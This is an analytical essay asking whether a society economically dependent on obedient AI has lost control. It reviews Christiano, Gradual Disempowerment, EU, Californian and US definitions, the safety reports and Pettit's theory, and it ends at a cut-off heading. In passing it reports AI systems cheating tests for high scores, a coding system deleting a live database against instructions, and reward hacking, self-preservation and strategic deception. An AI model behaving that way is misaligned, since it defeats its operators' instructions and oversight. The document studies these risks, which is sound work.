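# Does economic dependence on AI amount to a loss of human control over society?

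## The question and an example to test it on

People would be economically dependent on artificial intelligence (AI) if their living came from AI-run production that they could neither replace nor bargain with. Some AI risk researchers think such a society would have lost control of its future, even if no AI system ever disobeyed an order. If they are right, building obedient machines does not solve the problem of control, because ordinary automation can cause the same loss. If they are wrong, people in such a society may still be in charge of it, even if they are less secure or less influential than their grandparents were, or live under unfamiliar institutions.

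### Jobs, autonomy and control

Discussions of automation tend to treat three different losses as one. The first is the loss of a job. A bookkeeper who loses her job to software may find other work, live on savings or retire, and how badly off she is depends on which of these she does.

Economic autonomy is the broader ability to secure a living and affect what the economy produces through one's own work, spending or property, without needing the goodwill of a particular firm or official. A landlord with no job has plenty of it, while a miner in a company town, where one firm provides the jobs, the housing and the shop, has very little. People who lose this autonomy entirely fall into economic dependence, which means their living comes from a source they can neither replace nor bargain with.

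Control of a society differs from both, because no individual has it. Popular control is the ability of a society's members, acting together, to set its direction and correct its course. Voters exercise it when they throw out a government and reverse its policies. People can have economic autonomy without it. A peasant who fed his family from his own land under an absolute monarch had some autonomy but no say in government. It is harder to find a whole population that is economically dependent and still in charge. Retired people on a state pension come close, and few people would say they have lost control of their country. But they live among other citizens who work and pay taxes, so their case is only limited evidence that a whole population could be dependent and keep control.

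An argument from automation to loss of control therefore has to show that losing jobs means losing autonomy, and that losing autonomy means losing control. The first step is fairly easy to accept if machines do nearly all the work and most people do not own the machines. The second is usually explained by a loss of leverage, meaning the pressure a group can exert by withdrawing its work, spending, taxes or obedience. But votes have an effect because officials follow the rules about counting them and stepping down, which is not leverage in this sense. Anyone who holds that economic dependence amounts to loss of control has to explain why votes would stop having an effect once voters have little leverage.

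### The example country

Imagine a rich country some decades from now. AI-run firms produce nearly everything, from food and electricity to software and legal advice. Human work earns about 3% of national income, mostly in the few jobs for which people still insist on a person, such as some care work, live performance and serving in parliament. Nearly everyone else lives on a public payment worth more than today's median wage, which the state funds by taxing the firms. Elections take place on schedule, with rival parties and an honest count. Every AI system does what its operator (the firm, ministry or person that runs it) asks, and the operator can switch it off.

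The example is deliberately favourable to people. Nobody is destitute, no machine rebels and no general has cancelled an election, so if people have lost control, something about their dependence must explain it. The example excludes technical loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. It leaves open whether the elections still decide anything important, because assuming that they do would settle the question in advance.

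The description also leaves four features open, and each of them could change the answer.

- Who owns the firms. To begin with, a small minority of citizens holds nearly all the shares. That is not a wild extrapolation: according to The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality* (2026), a Federal Reserve survey for 2025 found that the wealthiest tenth of US households held nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half 2%. The owner could instead be the state, a foreign company or all citizens in equal parts.
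- How secure the payment is. An ordinary law sets it, so a majority in parliament can cut it in any year's budget. A constitution might protect it better. A minister with the power to withhold it from individuals would make it much worse.
- What a shutdown would cost. Any operator can turn off any system, but if all of them went off together, food deliveries, power and hospital care would fail within days, because hardly anybody still knows how to run them by hand. A country with reserves, manual backups and trained crews could manage for longer.
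- Whether people chose the arrangement. Nobody voted for it. Firms automated one at a time and customers bought the cheaper goods. In another version of the country, citizens debate the change, approve it in a referendum and keep a way back.

Changing these one at a time helps show which of them matters. For example, if popular control would be safe once citizens owned the firms in equal shares, then the problem was concentrated ownership rather than dependence on AI.

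### Where the question came from

*What failure looks like* (2019), a post by Paul Christiano on the forum LessWrong, describes how people could lose control of society while growing richer. Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, wanted to replace the stock picture of AI catastrophe, in which a malicious system takes its makers by surprise, with one he found more realistic.

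Christiano starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes or increasing wealth on paper, and goals that are harder to measure, such as preventing crime or having effective control over resources. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies against a measurable score, so it helps much more with the first kind. In his scenario, companies get better at producing profit, police forces at producing a sense of security, and legislators at seeming to deal with problems, until improvements on these measures no longer mean that people are getting what they wanted. Investors still own their shares, but advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has had an effect on the world. Christiano expected that people "really will be getting richer for a while", and that there might be no single moment when everyone agreed that things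 had gone wrong. He called this "going out with a whimper". A second part of the post describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves and end matters "with a bang".

Christiano explained in the comments that he was describing what happens if people fail at intent alignment, which means building AI that tries to do what its operator wants. His median expectation was that they would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. The example country assumes that they have succeeded, so most of his mechanism does not apply to it. One part still applies, because an obedient system whose operator asks for higher profits or better satisfaction scores will deliver exactly those. The operator then causes any gap between the score and the real aim.

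Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, objected in the same thread that such halfway states are unstable. He argued that people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI and to undo harms such as the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo such harms, he thought, they would go on to lose nearly everything. His reasoning would put the example country at the good end, with its people in charge. But Shulman assumes that people with obedient AI can act together through it. In the example country, most citizens operate nothing larger than a household assistant, and someone else controls the systems that run the economy.

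Most people now meet the argument in the form that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues gave it in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). *Gradual Disempowerment* drops the assumption that alignment fails. It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if AI improves in small steps and no system seeks power. A version for the International Conference on Machine Learning followed in July, titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for institutions as well as machines, so an economy or a government is aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want.

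Their argument consists of six claims, in this order:

1. People take part in large societal systems, such as economies and governments, which they influence and which shape their future. These systems serve human preferences fairly well, but not automatically.
2. Two things keep the systems aligned. One is explicit human action, such as voting and consumer choice. The other is implicit, and comes from the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
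3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, people become less able to align them by either route, and the results might drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively and make the drift worse.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate it in the rest. Economic power can shape regulation, for instance, and regulation can produce more economic power.
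6. If the systems become more and more misaligned, especially together, people would probably end up disempowered, which the authors define as being "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". At the extreme they might be unable to feed themselves. The authors class that as an existential catastrophe.

Claims 2 and 3 bear most directly on economic dependence. Explicit steering is what people do on purpose to push a system in some direction, such as voting, boycotting a company, going on strike, giving to a cause or buying products that fit their values. Implicit alignment needs no such purpose. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate it with a cup of coffee. A customer in a rich country can rely on finding one because farmers, shippers and baristas keep up the supply, mostly out of self-interest. She can pay for it mainly because she does useful work herself. Kulveit and colleagues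 argue that, similarly, the need for educated workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers pushed governments to build schools and extend political rights, whatever rulers privately thought of the public.

The two kinds overlap. A strike counts as explicit steering, but it succeeds only when the employer needs the strikers, just as a boycott succeeds only when the company needs the customers' money. For these tools, claim 3 is true almost by definition, since a group that nobody needs has nothing of value to withdraw. Voting is the difficult case. Ballots remain valid when voters stop working, so the claim that they would lose their force is a prediction about how officials, parties and firms would behave. Kulveit and colleagues make that prediction because they expect that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented.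 The example country keeps its elections so that this prediction can be examined separately from the easier point about strikes.

Evidence is also limited, as the paper partly acknowledges. It says that implicit alignment is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it. This plausibly explains why people might underrate it, but it also means that nobody has watched a modern economy stop needing human participation. Any estimate of what would follow has to rest on partial analogies, such as countries that depend on oil revenue.

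The example country is close to what the paper calls relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth and purchasing power through shares, redistribution or a basic income, while their part in economic decisions shrinks. (In absolute disempowerment, the harsher version, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.) The one large difference is that in the paper's version AI systems themselves come to command a growing share of resources, and a few may in effect own themselves, whereas in the example country every system answers to an operator. Any influence most people lose there passes to other people, or to nobody if competition leaves each firm only one way to survive. The population meets at most half of the paper's definition of disempowerment, because people can still command resources, at least in the sense that they can buy a great deal, and it is unclear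 whether they can still influence outcomes.

Kulveit and colleagues say that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient" to prevent disempowerment. An example in which these methods have fully succeeded and all the machines obey is therefore a fair test of their view.

### Late 2026

No country is near the conditions of the example. In the United States, labour's share of output was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That was the lowest level since the series began in 1947, and still some fifty percentage points above the example country's 3%. (The decimals move with revisions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, had earlier put the previous quarter slightly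 lower.)

The record low also should not be attributed to AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, places it before the AI boom and cites Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who says recent productivity gains predate AI as well. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers, though he saw signs that it was substituting for younger and less experienced ones (Asianet Newsable, *Fed's Barr Urges Preparation For Possible 'Serious Short-Term Disruptions' In Labor Market*).

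The worry has nevertheless spread well beyond specialists. In October 2026 the American broadcaster CBS published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, a long explanation of gradual disempowerment for general readers. One article cannot show how many people share the fear, but it does show how the public now encounters it. In its example, the reader runs a company called Hammer Co. A rival buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply, customers want the cheapest hammer, and the reader must dismiss a well-liked staff or go out of business. Every other firm faces the same choice.

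From there CBS News moves quickly to much larger losses, which could come about in two ways. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, says that people who stop practising a task lose the ability to do it, and that when the system fails there may be no human who can repair it. Kulveit describes a loss of leverage. He says that states have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that states that no longer need them are less likely to be democratic. The article treats both as disempowerment, but if every citizen of the example country owned an equal share of the robots, Mitchell's worry would remain and Kulveit's might not.

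## How current definitions of loss of control treat economic dependence

Laws and official safety reports seldom mention disempowerment and instead use the term "loss of control", which other industries also use. For carmakers it can mean a skid that takes a vehicle off the driver's intended path, and in aviation it can mean an aircraft's departure from its planned flight path. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected such uses and found no common meaning across industries, and often several meanings within one. In many of these uses, someone steering a particular machine becomes unable to steer it. That meaning is hard to apply to an economy on which everyone depends, because nobody steers an economy as a pilot steers a plane.

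Whether the example country has lost control therefore depends partly on whose definition one picks.

### Laws and codes of practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (AI that can perform many different tasks) accompanies the EU's AI Act. It requires the companies it covers to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control. The Code describes this risk as coming from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted by Stix and colleagues).

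The example country does not meet this definition, because operators direct every system and can switch it off. Most citizens can do neither, but they have not lost these powers because they never had them. A bookkeeper, for example, could not shut down her bank's software before automation either. The definition also refers to humans without specifying which ones, so one competent operator per model is enough to prevent a loss of control in this sense.

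The case is harder to judge when a shutdown would cause great damage. Many different products can run on the same model, which is the trained program underneath them. If most of the country's firms relied on a single model, its operator could still shut it down, but the damage would be so great that nobody would dare. The Code's wording covers the ability to shut a model down but not the damage that would result, so this case still doesn't count as a loss of control. A regulator might argue, however, that people do not really have an ability if the damage would always stop them from using it.

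By contrast, Stix and colleagues suggest that the Code's definition arguably covers some small present-day failures. A user cannot reliably direct a system that cheats on a test to get a high score, and one coding system wiped a live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. A single coding assistant that violates its instructions may therefore count as a loss of control, even though an entire economy too dependent on AI to switch it off does not.

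*California SB 53* (2025) is narrower. It applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The harm must also reach a threshold, which a California Assembly analysis of the bill gives as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The example country meets neither condition, because no model there evades anyone's control and firms replace their staff one at a time over decades, not in a single incident.

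Another clause comes closer to covering economic dependence, because it concerns models that act without meaningful human oversight. But it applies only to cyberattacks and to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, so it does not cover an AI-run firm that lawfully sells groceries without human oversight.

Developers must also report loss of control of a model if it causes injury or major property damage, according to *California's SB 53*, a summary of the law by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation. They have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These deadlines suit events that someone discovers on a particular day, but it is hard to say when a population became dependent on AI.

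The longest definition is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely various AI incidents are, including loss of control. As Stix and colleagues quote it, the definition covers a system that acts against its instructions, breaks or alters its rules, exceeds its intended scope, pursues goals its designers or operators did not intend, or subverts oversight or shutdown. In each case the system departs from what people wanted, so the definition does not cover the machines in the example country, which do what people want.

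The bill also includes a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". An obedient system can be unpredictable. If an operator asks for higher profits, the system may find a method the operator never imagined, and thousands of firms doing this at once may produce results nobody foresaw. This clause supports the view that the example country has lost control more than anything else in the legal texts. It still gives only limited support, because it concerns the behaviour of a system, whereas any harm in the example country would come from many systems together and from the people who own them.

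### Active and passive loss of control

The International AI Safety Reports are research reviews written for governments by a large group of experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first edition, published in January 2025, defined loss of control as AI systems coming to operate "outside of anyone's control", with no clear way for people to regain it. This is stricter than the EU wording. The wiped database would not count, because people easily regained control of the system that wiped it. A system that even one person controls would not count either.

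The first edition nevertheless allowed for a case closer to the example country, because it separated active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, whether or not anybody designed them to. In passive loss of control, people no longer exercise meaningful oversight of the decisions they have handed to AI systems, even though the systems do not resist them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises how this could happen. Competition and strong trust in the systems lead people to delegate important decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise effectively.

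Suppose a ministry in the example country lets an AI system divide the health budget among hospitals. At first an official checks each decision. Later the system makes thousands of adjustments a day, its results look good, and the official approves the adjustments without reading them. The system would still comply if she overruled it, but she no longer has any basis for doing so.

Passive loss of control could easily happen in the example country, but it and economic dependence can each occur without the other. If every firm kept a few managers who understood what its systems were doing and often overruled them, and the regulator employed enough engineers to check, there would be no passive loss of control, even though nearly everyone would still depend on the public payment. In another country, most people might farm or run small businesses while the central bank's AI system sets interest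 rates by a method that no official can explain. People there would have passively lost control of an important decision while earning their own living. Dependence might make oversight more likely to lapse, but that causal claim needs its own evidence.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) keep the distinction in the second edition of the report, but only in a footnote. The section on loss of control covers active scenarios, and the footnote refers readers to the section on human autonomy for a partial discussion of scenarios like the passive ones. The reworded definition requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", although the executive summary keeps the older phrase about having no clear path. The example country would meet this new condition, since a return to human operation would certainly be extremely costly, but it still falls outside the definition because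 its systems remain under someone's control.

The same section lists three conditions for a loss of control. AI systems need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. The systems in the example country have plenty of opportunity, since they run its power supply and hospitals, and they may well be capable enough, but they lack the harmful propensity. Some experts believe that loss of control could end in the marginalisation of humanity, which is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues fear from ordinary automation. Under the 2026 definition, then, this outcome counts as a loss of control if AI systems cause it by undermining control, but not if it results from markets adopting AI systems that do as they are told.

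The report's structure supports the same conclusion. Bengio, Clare and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put loss of control under malfunctions, next to unreliable software, and put labour-market effects and threats to human autonomy under systemic risks, which come from the widespread deployment of AI across society. (The EU Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, but in EU law that term means a risk of large-scale harm from a model.) Nothing has malfunctioned in the example country, so its problems would belong under systemic risks.

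Neither the labour-market section nor the autonomy section fully covers economic dependence. The labour-market section is about employment, wages and inequality, including a possible shift of earnings from workers to the owners of capital. The autonomy section is mainly about effects on individuals, such as weaker critical thinking, excessive trust in automated advice, and emotional dependence on chatbots. A citizen of the example country could have an adequate income, think critically and have no emotional dependence on chatbots, and still live in a society whose course she and her fellow citizens could not change.

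The table of contents is weak evidence of how the writers viewed dependence, because they had to put each subject somewhere and had deliberately narrowed this edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They knew the argument about dependence, since Raymond Douglas, the second author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, was in the writing group.

Five months later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) included passive loss of control in the definition itself. It defines loss of control as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path back, including when people passively cede control. Bengio sat on the steering committee, and Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 safety report, also contributed. Given this overlap, the difference between the two documents probably reflects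 their different purposes more than any disagreement about what loss of control is.

The Singapore Consensus, in its glossary, explains control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where necessary so that it behaves as desired. An off switch is not enough under this definition, because somebody also has to monitor the system. The example country has therefore kept control if operators still monitor its AI systems, and has lost it if they stopped years ago and have no realistic way to resume. The example doesn't specify which is the case. The citizens' source of income doesn't affect the answer.

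### Two reviews that set dependence aside

Stix and colleagues wanted to know what researchers have in mind when they describe a loss of control in detail. They started with 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and applied three filters:

- A passage had to contain a scenario, either as a detailed story of the events leading to an outcome or as a detailed argument about how an AI system could cause it.
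- The scenario had to fit at least one of four definitions, namely those of the EU Code, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the 2025 safety report and the earlier Singapore Consensus. Forty scenarios did.
- The outcome had to be concrete enough for the authors to estimate its economic impact, from published figures or a rough calculation of their own. This left 12.

Of the 12, four end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve a large war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. The paper acknowledges that extinction may be over-represented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

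They then ranked the scenarios by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using economic impact as a stand-in for both. The scale has three degrees. Deviation covers harm below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of threats to the nation. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control covers harm that is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

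Stix and colleagues put human disempowerment outside their scope, citing their method and its "uncertain nature". People in the example country are richer than people today, so a measure of economic damage would not detect their disempowerment even if they had lost all influence over their government. Yet Stix and colleagues describe the top of their scale as the point at which humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense. Permanent disempowerment would meet that description, so it belongs on the scale in principle, even though it cannot be placed there by its cost in dollars.

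Stix and colleagues do describe a "state of vulnerability" that fits the example country well. In this state, AI systems have, or could get, enough access, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it, such as an alignment failure or an ordinary malfunction. The researchers think malfunctions might still occur even if alignment were completely solved. A country that runs its food and power on AI would be badly exposed to a malfunction. On this view, dependence is a danger that comes before loss of control rather than a form of it.

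Uuk and colleagues assessed the experimental evidence for loss of control by examining 19 studies for signs of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal from training), persuasion, reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting loopholes), self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. They judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence rather than a probability. Six of the eight properties received the same rating. The evidence on autonomous replication was too conflicted to support a judgement, and the evidence on situational awareness leaned slightly against it. The studies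 covered systems available up to mid-2025, which Uuk and colleagues describe as a generation behind.

Uuk and colleagues excluded passive loss of control and also delegated control, in which a system acts on its estimate of what people would approve of without waiting for commands. The second exclusion matters here because an AI-run firm would probably work in much that way. Uuk and colleagues say that delegated control raises its own safety problems. They concentrated on systems that seek power because a system that actively resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. That is a sensible reason to study such systems first, but it does not imply that the excluded cases are harmless or fall outside the concept. Uuk and colleagues themselves report an argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that handing all decisions to AI would itself lead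 to a loss of control.

Both reviews excluded cases of economic dependence before counting, so the fact that neither identified it as a loss of control, across 130 works and 19 experiments, is not evidence that it isn't one. For the same reason, the rating "weakly plausible" cannot be applied to gradual disempowerment. All eight properties describe AI systems, and none of them would change if every citizen of the example country got her job back. The exclusions show where the research effort has gone. Researchers can test a model for deception in a laboratory, but they have no comparable test for whether a society still supervises its economy.

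### Dependence as an erosion of control

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on national security, does include dependence among its three routes to loss of control. In that route, companies and armed forces become so dependent on automation that people no longer have meaningful control. In the other two, somebody deliberately releases a dangerous system, or automated AI research outruns its safeguards. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was head of the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

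One account of loss of control describes a gradual route called the erosion of control. Firms that let AI guide their decisions outpace firms that refuse, so the rest have to follow. AI-managed business then moves so fast that people need more AI to keep up, and they entrust it with larger decisions, moving from office tasks to the running of whole departments and supply chains. Eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills they would need to take over. Armed forces cannot give it up either, because rivals would outmatch them. No system seizes power in this account, and each step looks reasonable when people take it.

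Much of this matches what happened in the example country. But Hendrycks and colleagues combine two conditions that need not go together: stopping the machines has become too expensive, and people no longer manage them. They draw a comparison with the power grid, which meets only the first condition. A modern country cannot switch off its grid without immense cost, but few people would say that the grid has taken control of the country. Governments still regulate electricity prices, close power stations and decide what to build next. Dependence on something that people still manage is a vulnerability, and it looks like a loss of control only when they have stopped managing it.

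The example country clearly meets the condition about cost, but it meets the one about management only if its operators have stopped making real decisions. The passage also concludes that effective control ends up with the AI systems, whereas in the example it may end up with the people who own the firms. The passage is an argument about incentives and includes no study of firms or armies that have gone through these steps. It makes a good case that the process is possible but doesn't establish how often it would be completed.

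### What decides the verdict

| Definition | What counts as loss of control | Example country | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Humans cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No | Object: each model has an operator it obeys |
| *California SB 53* (catastrophic risk) | A model evades its developer or user, with mass harm in a single incident | No | Cause: no model evades anyone |
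| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | A system disobeys, subverts oversight or is unpredictable and harmful | Almost certainly no | Cause: the systems obey |
| Safety report 2025 | Systems are outside anyone's control with no clear path back, actively or passively | Active: no. Passive: only if oversight has lapsed | Cause, then recovery |
| Safety report 2026 | Systems are outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible (active cases) | No | Cause: no harmful propensity |
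| Singapore Consensus 2026 | Systems are outside human control with no clear path back, including when people cede control | Only if oversight has lapsed and cannot resume | Recovery, once oversight has lapsed |
| Uuk and colleagues | Developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system | No | Object and cause |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (erosion) | People depend so heavily on automation that they lose meaningful control | Largely yes | Recovery: stopping costs too much |

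Suppose the country in the example builds up reserves and trains crews who can run essential services by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues would then have much less reason to call the situation a case of eroded control, and the country would have a path back to control under the Singapore definition. The results under the EU and Californian definitions would not change. Suppose instead that one delivery system ignores its operator for an hour before engineers stop it. That may be a loss of control under the EU Code and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, but not under either safety report, because the engineers regained control easily.

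Under the official definitions, who owns the AI firms does not affect whether control has been lost. The result would be the same if every citizen held an equal share of the firms, or if one man operated every AI system in the country and cancelled the elections. As long as he supervised the systems properly, they would still be under someone's control, which is all the definitions require.

The most important part of a definition is therefore the thing to be controlled. Difficulty of recovery matters only if the definition already counts passive loss, and the cause of the loss distinguishes disobedient machines from obedient ones. If the thing to be controlled is a model or a system, a parliament that cuts the public payment or an election that no longer affects policy cannot count as a loss of control, because neither changes how a machine responds to its operator. Anyone who thinks the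 people of the example country have lost control must mean control of the society. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to this meaning when they write about an economy that people no longer manage, but their passage on erosion does not explain what managing it would involve or how many of the people would have to take part.

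## What it means for people to control a society

Several million people who disagree with one another have to control a society together, and it is not obvious what that means. One way to work it out is to describe how a single operator controls a machine, then see how much of that description still holds when a population controls a society.

### From a heating system to a country

A caretaker controls the heating in an office block if she can choose a temperature, notice when the building departs from it, and bring the building back without causing more disruption than she can accept. Each of these abilities can fail without the others. If the dial is locked, she can't choose a temperature. If the thermometers are broken, she can still choose one, but she won't find out that the top floor is freezing. If she can only cool the building by cutting off its electricity, including the lifts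 and computers, she will let it get very hot before she acts.

Control in this sense is an ability, so a caretaker who leaves the heating alone all month because it works well has not lost control. But a comfortable building does not prove that she has it. In mild weather the rooms would be pleasant even if the dial were not connected to the boiler, and she would discover the fault only by turning the dial or waiting for a cold day.

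Some thinkers have applied this picture to whole economies. According to Milton Mueller, the Polish economist Oskar Lange, who thought planners could replace markets with equations, claimed in his book *Introduction to Economic Cybernetics* that the regulation of an economy follows the same principles as the automatic regulation of equipment. The comparison is partly right, since governments set targets, read statistics and adjust their policies. But unlike one person setting a thermostat, a country's residents have to live under the same policies while wanting different results. Few of them can measure those results themselves, so they rely on what officials, journalists and firms tell them. Living under the same conditions for years may also change what they want.

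### Pettit on influence and control

In *Democratic control*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2012) sets out what it would take for people who disagree to control a state together. He treats control as influence that imposes a direction. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, recounts Pettit's illustration. A man waving his arms in the middle of a crossroads influences the traffic, because drivers brake and swerve, but he produces only chaos. A police officer who makes similar gestures controls the traffic, because her signals impose a pattern on it.

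For people to control their government, Pettit argues, they need influence over it, and that influence must push it in a direction they find acceptable. The influence has to meet three conditions:

- It must be individualised, so that each citizen has a share in it and not only the people as a mass. Pettit would secure this with open elections and by letting individuals contest particular decisions.
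- It must be unconditioned, which means that it does not depend on anyone's willingness to go along with it. Pettit thinks this depends on the "resistive character of the citizenry", roughly their readiness to push back against a government that ignores them.
- It must be efficacious, or strong enough to make a real difference to what the government does. Pettit would protect it against distortion by electoral pressures and private lobbies.

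Economic dependence bears most directly on the second condition. Citizens who can strike or withhold taxes can push back without relying on the government's good nature. If the citizens of the example country have no such means, and officials respect election results only out of decency, then the citizens' influence depends on that decency. They would fall short of popular control in Pettit's sense even if every vote were counted honestly. Whether decency would really become officials' only reason to respect elections is a factual question that Pettit's theory cannot answer.

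*The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (Pettit, 2019) argues that a state can conform to the will of its citizens if they control it, which requires only that they share equally in imposing limits on what it may do. This is less demanding than the two rival ideas Pettit rejects, consent and command. Consent fails because no state can get every citizen to agree to every law, and the freedom to leave is worth little when other countries may refuse entry or be just as bad. Command would require the people to form a single will for the state to carry out, but a majority's will is not the will of the minority it defeats.

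Pettit explains the idea with a passport. Suppose you spend too much on impulsive weekend trips abroad, so you give a friend your passport and tell him to return it only at a week's notice. When he refuses to hand it over on a Friday night, he interferes with your plans, but on your terms. Pettit admits that the state is different, since nobody set it up by private agreement and it has to treat millions of people at once. He thinks citizens could still be in a similar position if they had equal access to a system of influence that held the state to constraints that everyone willing to live on equal terms with others was ready to accept.

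Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" of whether such a system is strong enough. If it is, citizens who dislike a government decision can regard it as bad luck, like a natural accident, and have no reason to resent it as somebody else's will imposed on them. Suppose the parliament of the example country cuts the public payment by a tenth. A citizen who voted for the losing side can call this bad luck if the winners had to defend the cut on grounds that everyone considers relevant, such as the cost of flood defences, and if she had the same chance as anybody else to oppose it. She can't call it bad luck if the cut passed because the main shareholders of the AI firms wanted it.

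Pettit also imagines a ruling committee that always decides on grounds that everyone considers relevant. Its decisions would be as fair as anyone could ask, but he says the citizens would still have a complaint because nothing forces the committee to decide this way. They would live under domination (exposure to another's power to interfere at will) until other institutions could hold the committee to its standards. On this view, a long record of good decisions is not enough to show that people are in control.

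### When citizens agree on rules but not on results

Ingham argues that Pettit uses two different notions of popular control. In Pettit's theory, citizens' influence must give the state a direction that every citizen is actually disposed to accept, if they are willing to live on equal terms with the rest. Ingham doubts that hedge fund managers and assembly-line workers will find any such direction. Pettit requires less when he describes how a democracy might work in practice. Citizens argue in terms that all sides regard as relevant, shared rules of policy-making gradually emerge, and the government may not break any rule that everyone accepts. A policy can pass that test even if every citizen rejects it, because each may reject it for breaking a rule that only some of them accept.

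Ingham uses a small formal model to show how odd the results can be. A government can choose between three policies, *x*, *y* and *z*, and he represents each rule as the set of policies it permits. Efficiency permits all three, equal opportunity permits *x* and *y*, and merit permits only *y*. John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only where they benefit the worst-off, permits only *x*. The government prefers *z* to *x* and *x* to *y*, but it must respect every rule that both of the model's two citizens accept.

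| | Citizen 1 accepts | Citizen 2 accepts | Policies the shared rules permit | Government picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Efficiency, equal opportunity | Efficiency, equal opportunity, merit | *x* or *y* | *x* |
| After | Efficiency, equal opportunity | Efficiency, difference principle | *x*, *y* or *z* | *z* |

At first, citizen 2 objects to *x* because it violates merit. Then she comes to regard *x* as the only acceptable policy. But in doing so she gives up equal opportunity, so the two citizens no longer share the rule that excluded *z*. The government switches to *z*, which neither citizen accepts, even though both would now accept *x*. Ingham proves that under popular control as Pettit models it, either the government sometimes responds perversely in this way, or a single citizen's views determine its policy, as a dictator's would.

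The proof concerns a government bound only by rules that everybody accepts. Real governments also face elections, and a government that chose *z* against the wishes of both citizens would probably lose the next election. Still, the example shows that shared rules are not enough for control; policy also has to move in roughly the right direction when people change their minds.

A workable account of popular control therefore need not require unanimity. People control their society to the extent that, with roughly equal influence, they can choose its general direction and limits, find out when governments or firms depart from them, and get those departures corrected without intolerable hardship or reliance on the goodwill of whoever has to change course. Pettit calls popular control a regulative ideal, which existing democracies only partly achieve.

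Citizens can have this kind of control without supervising everything themselves. According to a summary by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Pettit thinks unelected bodies such as electoral commissions and central banks can remain under popular control if their members are likely to decide as ordinary citizens would, have a clear and limited brief, report regularly to the public and are occasionally questioned by elected politicians. The example country would need bodies of this kind to monitor its AI systems, since few voters could do it. The summary's writer suspects that real appointments are less principled than the theory suggests, and says party politics sometimes dominates them in Ireland. If the owners of the AI firms could choose their own inspectors, citizens would lose their main way of noticing that something had gone wrong.

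### Tracking and tracing

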